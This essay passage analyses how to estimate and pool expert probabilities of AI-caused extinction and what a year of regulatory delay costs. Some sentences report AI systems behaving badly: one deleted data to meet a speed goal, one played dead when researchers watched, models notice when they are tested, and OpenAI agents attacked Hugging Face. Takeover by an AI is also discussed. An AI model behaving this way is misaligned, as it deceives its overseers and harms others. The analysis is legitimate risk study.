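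Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even a good track record cannot reveal whether a forecaster tends to overestimate tiny risks. They are responding to the idea that a forecaster with such a record could be trusted without giving reasons.

Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large set of events. The sets are different, but in both the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know every true probability. F reports it exactly, while G never reports less than 1 percent and so overstates a one-in-a-million chance ten-thousandfold. F is better by construction, but how many forecasts would it take to find that out?

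The two usual scoring rules are the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score on either is 0. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1 percent and, as expected, does not happen. F, who forecast 0.1 percent, gets a log score of about -0.001 and a Brier score of 0.000001. G, who forecast 1 percent, exaggerated the risk tenfold but scores only slightly worse, with about -0.010 and 0.0001.

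Only one event in a hundred is rare enough for F's and G's forecasts to differ, so F's average advantage per forecast is about 0.000025 on the log score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck moves individual scores up or down by about 0.3. Being 95 percent sure that F will score better than G would therefore take about a hundred million forecasts from each of them under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. If G's floor is ε, the required number grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, so smaller exaggerations are even harder to detect.

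The arithmetic is sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding from it that such a bias is "simply empirically undetectable". The numbers are huge because very few of the questions concern rare events and F and G never answer the same ones. Suppose instead that G gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If those estimates were right, the chance that none of the events happened would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. If none did happen, that would be good evidence that G inflates small risks. For a forecaster who gave each event a 10 percent chance, about 30 questions would be enough.

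Nobody seems to have given such a test to the people who quote a p(doom). It would be worth doing, but it wouldn't settle whether they exaggerate this particular risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster with an excellent record on elections would persuade no one that aliens will land within a year, because skill at one kind of question need not carry over to another. That objection is more damaging than the one about the hundred million forecasts, and it applies equally to superforecasters who think the risk is tiny.

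### Which way the biases run

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high, partly because of selection. People often go into AI because they expect it to change the world, which makes it easy for them to imagine it changing the world for the worse. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who already worry about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such effects can be. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience answered a question adapted from one put to AI researchers. The audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, while the researchers' was 5 percent. The wording differed slightly and the questions were asked more than two years apart, but the choice to attend probably explains much of the gap.

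Selection can also remove worried people from the profession. Anyone convinced that AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, so some of the most pessimistic potential researchers are missing, and a poll of Anthropic's staff today, for example, would not include Coxon.

The next reason is group loyalty. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. titotal describes how this might happen without anyone being insincere. A respected thinker offers 5 percent as a rough guess, others start from it when making their own, and 5 percent soon becomes the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1 percent, that might have become the moderate position instead.

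Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question from the AI Impacts survey. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than human experts give. But the models learned from much the same text, so their answers are closer to a single opinion than to 241 independent ones, and their agreement is worth very little as evidence.

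Outside the safety community, social pressure has mostly discouraged people from voicing fears of extreme risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that for years people in politics could not make the extinction claim without risking their careers. According to Axios, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried some of their leaders are.

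Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side. This is their weakest reason, because nobody would be left to look at the scores after an extinction, so the incentive disappears. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a warning that, because "points won't matter if everybody dies", predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, probably lean optimistic.

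They add in a footnote that the rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their beliefs, although the median may be closer to what they really think. The mean is suitable for estimating expected harm. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the danger is negligible, but allows a 10 percent chance that it is as high as one in ten, has a mean of 1 percent and a median near zero, and the expected loss depends on the mean.

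titotal's "humility bias" is a better reason for suspecting inflation. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to call an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano 99 percent unlikely, so he gives it a 5 percent chance over the next fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Some of the 5 percents in the AI Impacts survey may have come about in the same way. It is harder to explain the higher median, 9 percent, among respondents who had thought about the subject a lot, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

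Fear can also keep people from examining the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits that he resisted thinking about the question because he might not like the duties that came with the answer. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years, he could face his infant grandson without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because someone told him that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. He says that until recently his own arguments against the danger were the kind that make better-informed people roll their eyes.

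Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates but set them aside as less persuasive and outside their scope. They argue that because high estimates are being used to justify restricting people's freedom, the advocates of restriction carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule for legislators, but examining biases in only one direction is not a sound way to find out how large the risk is. No one has measured any of the biases well enough to say whether, on balance, they make the estimates too high or too low.

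### Building an estimate from parts

The most direct reply to the missing reference class is that parts of the event have precedents, even though the whole may not. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson breaks AI extinction into three steps: someone builds an AI more capable than people, the AI fails to share human goals, and the less capable species dies out. Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each step from history and multiplying the results.

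For supercapable AI he points to chess, Go and standardised tests, where machines already beat most or all people. For misalignment he mentions a system that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted the data because that was quicker, and another that learned to play dead when researchers were watching. Companies and employees that fail to serve the people they work for are older examples of the same problem. For the last step he cites the species humans have wiped out. Since people came to dominate the planet, extinctions have run at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

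Someone who puts these steps at 80, 30 and 20 percent gets an overall risk of 4.8 percent. A more sceptical person might choose 50, 10 and 2 percent, which gives 0.1 percent. Neither set of numbers is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of nearly fifty. Tokson's method still relies on guesswork, but it lets the two people see that they disagree most about the last step and focus their argument there.

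Each probability also has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened, which is easy to get wrong. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each one, which comes to 1 in 64. Trump cleared all six. A candidate strong enough to survive the early hurdles was likely to survive the later ones, so the later chances should have been much higher than 50 percent. Similarly, if companies had badly failed to align a superintelligence, other safeguards would probably be weak too. *The Economics of p(doom)* proposes a model with four component probabilities, and its authors knew of no attempt to get expert estimates for them.

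Two of Tokson's steps have better precedents now than when he wrote. AI systems have moved well beyond standardised tests, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a far more serious case of misaligned behaviour than a program that deletes its data. The case for the final step has hardly advanced. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) argues that even if a superintelligence had a motive to kill everyone, someone would still have to explain how it would do so. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation from those who predict this outcome. The best attempt he knows is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he finds it weak.

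Gowers thought the same book was better than he had expected. He also discusses a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies possible routes to extinction and gives examples of each, so people have at least tried to supply the missing step. Marcus's objection most weakens Coxon's claim that AI could kill us all. It is a weaker objection to estimates of extreme risk that include a permanent loss of control, because an AI could take power permanently without killing everyone.

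### What unreliability does and doesn't support

Some critics say that an event with no precedent cannot have a probability. Scott Alexander has repeatedly argued against this view, including in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. Forecasts of one-off events can be useful. In mid-December 2021, the crowd on Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, and by February 11, two weeks before the invasion, it gave 70 percent. But wars are much more common than extinctions, so this example is weaker evidence that forecasts of extinction are useful.

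Numbers also reveal disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that people can't interpret such figures. It could equally show why the figures help, since without one nobody would have noticed how differently Khan and her critics use the word "optimist". Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves when they say that 15 percent is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own threshold near 0.015 percent.

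If the estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be either higher or lower than they suggest. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of forgetting this and reasoning that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful, and say only that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates and that nobody can know. Yet they end by calling restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay reasonably asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The essay leaves the answer to a later instalment.

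Their case then depends on the principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson objects that this would invalidate a great deal of existing law. As worded it surely would, because reasonable people reject some of the beliefs behind most regulation. A weaker version, which requires better justification for rules that impose greater burdens, is much easier to defend. By that standard, a p(doom) of 10 percent is a poor basis for halting AI development, but it doesn't follow that a legislator may assume the probability is zero.

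### How the tournament's forecasters have done

Part of this dispute can now be tested. The 2022 tournament included many short-range questions as well as ones about extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how participants did on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known.

Everyone underestimated AI, the superforecasters most of all. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

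| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

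The experts may have done better on the AI questions because they expect more from technology than superforecasters do, which helps when progress is fast. On the climate questions, where progress was slower than both groups expected, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts' AI results therefore don't necessarily make their 3 percent estimate for extinction more trustworthy than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The four AI results also count for less than four independent successes, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind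 all of them.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if people trust these estimates at all, they should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. These results do not support that preference.

For p(doom), the institute's most important finding is that people's accuracy on the short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their views on the various long-term dangers. Thirty-eight questions over three years may be too few to reveal a modest relationship, but for now nobody can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

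Another measure, how well the tournament's participants predicted one another's answers, does seem to favour low estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were less worried. That may be right, but the pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone whose view is far from the crowd's will then usually predict the crowd badly, whether or not the crowd is right.

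Still, some people forecast better than others. On the tournament's resolved questions, the educated members of the public whom the institute tested scored around the 3rd percentile of participants, contrary to Shendruk's statement that studies show experts' guesses are no better than "yours or mine". However, individual participants failed to beat a rule that simply predicted no change. That rule also predicts that humanity will survive, and nobody would be alive to see that forecast fail.

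The superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares a panel's forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026. The panel rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological impact. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In the spring, both groups also forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. Their medians were about three and a half hours, and Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in a test before the survey closed. Greater impact need not mean greater danger, but anyone who quotes the 0.38 percent should mention that it predates ChatGPT and that superforecasters now expect more from AI.

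More records of this kind would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting milestones. Such records would show who understands the pace of AI, but readers would still have to judge whether the same people understand its dangers. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament doesn't resolve until 2030.

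### Interests and inside knowledge

People can't tell from the record whom to trust, so they look at motives. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Marcus says that every time somebody screams that AI will kill us all, investors put in billions more. Others suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that only big, established companies could comply with.

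Marcus may be right about the money, but he also thinks Coxon's account and Hubinger's reply give good reason to believe that people at some of these companies mean what they say about the danger. Sam Altman's record also suggests sincerity. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This was years before OpenAI had a chatbot to advertise, so he didn't invent the idea to sell ChatGPT, however he has used it since.

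Coxon gave up Anthropic equity that was two months from vesting, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, Axios reported. Someone who believes that alarm drives up valuations could see the OpenAI stake as a financial motive, though not a very convincing one. No one has pointed to a similar stake for Tsimerman. Just after winning a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, he announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Safety was not his only reason, since he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

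Personal sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but a large audience is not evidence of sincerity or accuracy. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's more than 100 million views with the 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI with a very similar complaint in 2024, and the roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference in attention to timing, because the public had turned against data centers in the meantime. Another part may be what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread both true and false claims. The agreement of Hubinger, Marks and their colleague Joe Benton with Coxon is also weaker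 evidence than four independent opinions would be, because they worked at the same company and presumably heard many of the same arguments.

A better reason to listen to these companies' staff is that they use models nobody outside has seen, and the gap may widen. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use, and one warned that outsiders would then have less information. Researchers at frontier companies also took the prospect of AI rapidly improving itself more seriously than academics did. This may be because they had seen more, or because people who believe in rapid self-improvement are more likely to apply for those jobs. Twenty-five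 interviews, from 182 invitations, aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

Insiders' direct experience is mostly relevant to the early steps of Tokson's chain. Coxon was describing something he had seen himself when he told Axios that models now realise when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. That observation deserves a lot of weight, as does his remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He has no comparable experience of how governments, armies and power companies would respond to a hostile AI, and Marcus says there is less reason to credit him or his colleagues with special expertise on that subject.

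### Five questions to ask about a warning

No single test separates good warnings from bad ones, but a legislator reading Hubinger's post could learn a fair amount by asking the following questions.

1. What is the mechanism? Hubinger gives part of one when he says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. He doesn't explain how a misaligned one would kill everybody, and she should ask him to, because critics can only challenge steps that he has spelled out.
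2. Which part of the claim does the speaker's expertise cover? Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to judge whether alignment research is on track, and much less well placed to judge whether society could contain a failure.
3. What has the speaker predicted before? Dated forecasts of AI milestones are the most useful kind. A good record on those supports the speaker's view of how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and supports the size of the danger much less.
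4. What does the speaker gain or lose by being believed? The same question applies to people who deny the danger, including investors and officials who have staked a good deal on fast progress.
5. What would change the speaker's mind? If Hubinger could name a result that would bring his figure down to 2 percent, or raise it to 30, other researchers could go and look for it. Someone who can't think of any such result, whether the figure is 90 percent or zero, is reporting a temperament more than an estimate.

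## Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose a legislator has put those five questions to everyone and still has three groups of sincere, informed people whose estimates differ by a factor of more than sixty. She can no longer reason from "if the experts are right," because they can't all be right. Field's two extremes were 99 percent and effectively zero. If she acts only on the estimate of the group she trusts most, she ignores the chance that she has picked the wrong group. She could instead weight each estimate by how much she trusts it, with weights that add up to 1, and combine them all.

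High estimates are harder to dismiss than one might expect. Suppose a policymaker is 90 percent sure that the safety leaders, whose median estimate was 25 percent, have frightened one another and that the real risk is zero. If she gives their median the other 10 percent of the weight, her own estimate is still 2.5 percent. To get below 1 percent, she would have to be more than 96 percent sure that the risk is zero.

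### Three ways to pool

The median is the middle estimate when all the estimates are sorted. One extreme estimate can't move it far, but it also doesn't reflect how far away the other estimates are. Estimates of 1, 5 and 6 percent have the same median as estimates of 1, 5 and 90 percent.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of each probability multiplied by its weight. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the clearest case for using it. If one expert has a sound model and nobody knows which one, the arithmetic mean is exactly right.

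The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 25 percent becomes 1 to 3. It then raises each group's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and turns the product back into a probability. Very low estimates strongly affect the result. If one expert says 10 percent and another says one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5 percent, but the geometric mean with equal weights falls about a thousandfold.

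*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. This method beat the other two in both of the large empirical comparisons cited there. But such comparisons need questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about how best to combine estimates of extinction risk. The method also has the advantage that, if all the experts agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence counts, pooling their estimates before or after they update on it gives the same result.

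The geometric mean of odds has two drawbacks. If anyone with a positive weight gives a probability of exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever everybody else thinks. The pooled probabilities of all possible outcomes may also not add up to 1. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the others. The pooled probability of each outcome is 32.5 percent, so the total is only 97.5 percent.

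A commenter on that essay replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain. The example shows how giving everyone equal weight can mislead. But we can give the tenth person's estimate no weight because we know how lotteries work, and nobody knows enough about AI to dismiss the safety leaders' or the superforecasters' estimates in the same way.

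### A worked example

The table uses one estimate from each of three groups. The weights are purely illustrative. The safety leaders get little weight because people attend such summits when they are already worried, and the superforecasters get half the total because of their general forecasting record.

| Group | Estimate | Odds | Weight | Contribution to arithmetic mean | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
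| Safety leaders | 25% | 1 to 3 | 0.1 | 2.50 points | 53% |
| AI authors | 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.4 | 2.00 points | 43% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 to 262 | 0.5 | 0.19 points | 4% |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 4.69% | 100% |

The arithmetic mean is about 4.7 percent. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 to 59, or 1.7 percent. The weighted median isn't useful here because the superforecasters have exactly half the weight. It could be anything from 0.38 to 5 percent, and a slight change in their weight would move it to one end or the other.

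Over half of the 4.7 percent arithmetic mean comes from the group with the smallest weight, 59 people at one summit. Removing this group and scaling up the other weights to compensate lowers the mean to 2.4 percent. Doubling the group's weight to 0.2 and reducing the superforecasters' weight by the same amount raises it to 7.2 percent. The superforecasters' estimate has little effect on the arithmetic mean. If they had said 0.038 percent, a tenth of their actual estimate, the arithmetic mean would still be 4.5 percent, though the geometric mean would drop to 0.5 percent.

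So the weights need more justification than they usually get, but there is little evidence for choosing them. Superforecasters and domain experts were equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions, which gives no reason to prefer either group.

Which mean to use depends on why the groups disagree. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the arithmetic mean, as an exception to its default, when estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The dispute over whether advanced AI will be a tool or an agent looks a lot like that. But the tournament's forecasters had months to take in one another's arguments, so their answers are closer to all-things-considered views, which favors the default. For estimating an expected loss, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice, because it follows from treating the weights as each group's chance of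 being right. The 1.7 percent is a useful check on how much depends on a small and worried group.

Even 4.7 percent may be low for this purpose, because it is a mean of medians. The safety leaders' mean was 34 percent, and the AI authors' mean on the 100-year question was 14 percent. Using those means, and keeping the superforecasters at 0.38 percent, gives 9.2 percent. The higher figure isn't obviously better, because it counts every very high answer in full, including careless ones. But anyone who quotes 4.7 percent should know that using medians roughly halves the estimate.

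### Whether averages mislead

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a philanthropic fund, argues that quoting averages makes AI look more dangerous than it probably is. It divides the path from the invention of human-level AI to catastrophe into six steps, much as Tokson used three, and reports a survey in which 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent. The essay then generates thousands of artificial forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. One very low answer makes the product very low, and high answers at other steps can't offset it because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. More than half of the artificial forecasts are below 3 percent, and their geometric mean of odds is 1.6 percent.

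As a smaller example, suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and the true probability of each step is equally likely to be 90 percent or 10 percent. Of the four equally likely cases, the risk is 81 percent in one, 9 percent in two, and 1 percent in the last. The risk is therefore 9 percent or less in three of the four cases, yet the mean is 25 percent, the same as we get by multiplying the two averages of 50 percent.

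With six independent steps, simulating the uncertainty also leaves the mean unchanged. The plain average of the essay's artificial forecasts is still roughly 10 percent, so the drop to 1.6 percent comes entirely from the choice of summary statistic. If the steps are linked, the mean goes up. In the two-step example, it rises to 41 percent if the steps are always both at 90 percent or both at 10 percent.

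Expected loss, however, still depends on the mean. Congress can't tell whether it is legislating for a safe world or a dangerous one, much as an insurer might know that one car in ten of a certain model has faulty brakes but not which ones. If the insurer based its premiums only on the typical, safe car, they wouldn't cover the claims from the faulty ones.

The essay is right that the spread matters for other decisions. The car's manufacturer would want to find the faulty batch, and the essay recommends spending much more on finding out which kind of world we live in. It also stresses that 1.6 percent isn't negligible, since most people would hesitate to donate bone marrow if they had a 1.6 percent chance of dying from it.

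### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling can also go wrong when people mistakenly treat experts as independent. Independent evidence can justify a conclusion more extreme than any individual estimate. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the case of two experts who both start at 50 percent on a claim, then come down to 25 percent after finding separate evidence against it. Someone who knows this should go down to 10 percent, because each expert has evidence the other lacks.

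The effect is large for small risks. Suppose two Anthropic researchers each initially put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, then each discovered something that raised their estimate to 10 percent. If the discoveries are independent, the combined estimate is 55 percent, and a third such researcher would raise it to 93 percent. But if all three were relying on the same test results, the combined estimate should stay at 10 percent.

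A large survey can contain much less information than its size suggests if respondents' errors are correlated. With a fairly mild correlation of 0.2 between every pair of respondents' errors, 2,778 respondents provide only about as much information as five independent ones. The survey's margin of error then reflects how precisely it measured the profession's opinion, but reveals very little about how close that opinion is to the truth. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection and doubt that pooling improves accuracy at all if most forecasters share the same biases. They also expect the problem to get worse. The 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range answers, so its published medians give participants in any repeat an obvious number to aim at.

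There are two signs that someone has wrongly treated experts' shared evidence as separate. One is a pooled figure higher or lower than every estimate that went into it. Whoever produced such a figure must have assumed separate evidence, and should be able to say what each expert knew that the others didn't. The other sign is a very narrow range around a pooled p(doom), justified by the number of people who answered.

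### Different disasters and different dates

The three estimates in the worked example describe different events. The safety leaders' estimate includes causes other than AI, the superforecasters' counts only a fall in the human population below 5,000, and the authors' covers 100 years instead of the period to 2100. The pooled figure of 4.7 percent is therefore not the probability of any single event, but it is good enough to show how pooling works and to give a rough idea of the scale of the risk.

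Part of the gap between optimists and pessimists is a disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a follow-up questionnaire in which participants had to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent without that assumption to 1 percent with it. Using 1 percent in the worked example raises the arithmetic mean only to 5.0 percent but the geometric mean to 2.7 percent.

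The period an estimate covers can matter even more. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI as 0.0001 percent by 2030 and 0.03 percent by 2050, so more than nine-tenths of their 0.38 percent by 2100 falls after 2050. The AI experts put over a third of their 3 percent before 2050. Spreading either figure evenly over the years would give a badly wrong estimate of the risk of waiting until 2030.

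The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much of a disagreement can depend on the time period considered. The project brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of harms that included a collapse in population or well-being, the medians were 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics mostly expected the danger later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

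We can't conclude that the two groups nearly agree about policy, because a danger that arrives in the 25th century leaves a lot of time to legislate. Comparing estimates with different time horizons can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is. Spread evenly over the years each covers, Hubinger's 10 percent comes to about 1 percent a year and the AI authors' 5 percent to about 0.05 percent, a twentyfold difference.

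Analysts can catch these errors with a tedious but reliable check. Before pooling the estimates, they can write next to each number the event, the last date on which it counts, and whatever the question told people to assume. If the entries don't match, they can look for another answer from the same group that fits better, as Hadshar's figures for 2030 and 2050 might.

### The missing baseline

Most estimates of extreme risk, like the answers to the AI Impacts survey, include an unstated guess about what governments will do. Some researchers may give a low estimate because they expect new rules. If Congress reads that estimate as the risk without new rules, it will undervalue the rules and may even decide that the danger is too small to need them.

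Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10 percent without effective rules and 2 percent with them, and gives a 60 percent chance that the rules will come. Her overall estimate is 5.2 percent. A legislator who hears only that number, and correctly believes that the rules would remove four-fifths of the risk, will calculate that passing them lowers the risk by 4.2 percentage points, when it would actually lower it by 8 points, from 10 percent to 2 percent.

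The risk without rules equals the stated estimate divided by 1 − qr, where q is the chance of regulation that the forecaster assumed and r is the share of the risk that regulation would remove. In her case that is 5.2 percent divided by 0.52, or 10 percent. If everyone behind the 4.7 percent figure had assumed a 50 percent chance of rules that halve the risk, the risk without rules would be 6.3 percent. The correction is large only when forecasters think regulation is both likely and effective.

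There is good evidence that some forecasters count on regulation. Hadshar reports that some tournament teams gave successful regulation as a reason for low estimates, while other teams gave its expected failure as a reason for high ones. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the main disputes was over how well society would respond to the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some panel members doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

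Nobody can work out q and r from a published median, because respondents made different assumptions and most never stated them. So 4.7 percent may understate the risk of doing nothing, and we can't say by how much. But adjusting every estimate upwards would be wrong, because a person who expects Congress to do nothing has already estimated the risk of doing nothing, and one who thinks bad rules would increase the danger may have given a figure that is too high.

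When a survey question doesn't mention policy, readers can't tell which policies the respondents assumed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* avoided this problem when it asked experts about lesser catastrophes by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. It specified a "business as usual" scenario in which companies and governments continue their present practices but add no new measures against AI risks. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe. In a second scenario, with practical safety measures in place, the number fell to five. Asking AI researchers for the same pair of estimates about extinction and permanent loss of control would cost little, and it would give Congress the number it needs, which is how much researchers expect safety measures to reduce those risks.

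## Estimating what a year of regulatory delay costs

A year of regulatory delay costs the protection that rules would have given during that year. Suppose Congress could have a law in force next January but takes a year longer. Let h be the hazard rate without the law, r the relative risk reduction (the share of the hazard that the law would remove while in force), and L the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. The chance of catastrophe during the year is h without the law and h × (1 − r) with it. The law would have lowered the chance by h × r, so

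expected cost of one year's delay = h × r × L.

For a longer delay the yearly costs add up, with each later year counting slightly less because the catastrophe may already have happened.

The harm from delay is only the share of the risk that the law would have removed, r, not the whole risk. If the risk over a decade is 4.7 percent and r is 5 percent, ten years without the law account for 5 percent of the total expected loss, and a single year accounts for about half a percent of it. The other 95 percent would remain even with the law. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and Congress is powerless to help should put the harm from delay near zero. If a law would increase the risk, r is negative and delay is a benefit.

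### A worked example

US agencies already put a price on preventing deaths, called the value of a statistical life. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys and from behaviour, such as workers taking dangerous jobs for extra pay.

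The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. The calculation below uses a round $13 million, close to the Department of Transportation's figure for 2023. Using $14.2 million instead would raise every result by about 9 percent.

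Valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at $13 million each gives a total of about $4,400 trillion, about 140 times annual US economic output. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth $4.4 billion. The table uses a purely illustrative assumption that a law would remove 5 percent of the hazard.

| Estimate of the risk | Hazard per year | Expected cost of a year's delay |
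|---|---|---|
| 4.7% over ten years (arithmetic mean) | 0.48% | $1.1 trillion |
| 1.7% over ten years (geometric mean of odds) | 0.17% | $375 billion |
| 4.7% spread evenly to 2100 | 0.065% | $143 billion |
| 0.38% spread evenly to 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.005% | $11 billion |
| 0.0001% by 2030 (superforecasters' own near-term estimate) | 0.00001% | $28 million |

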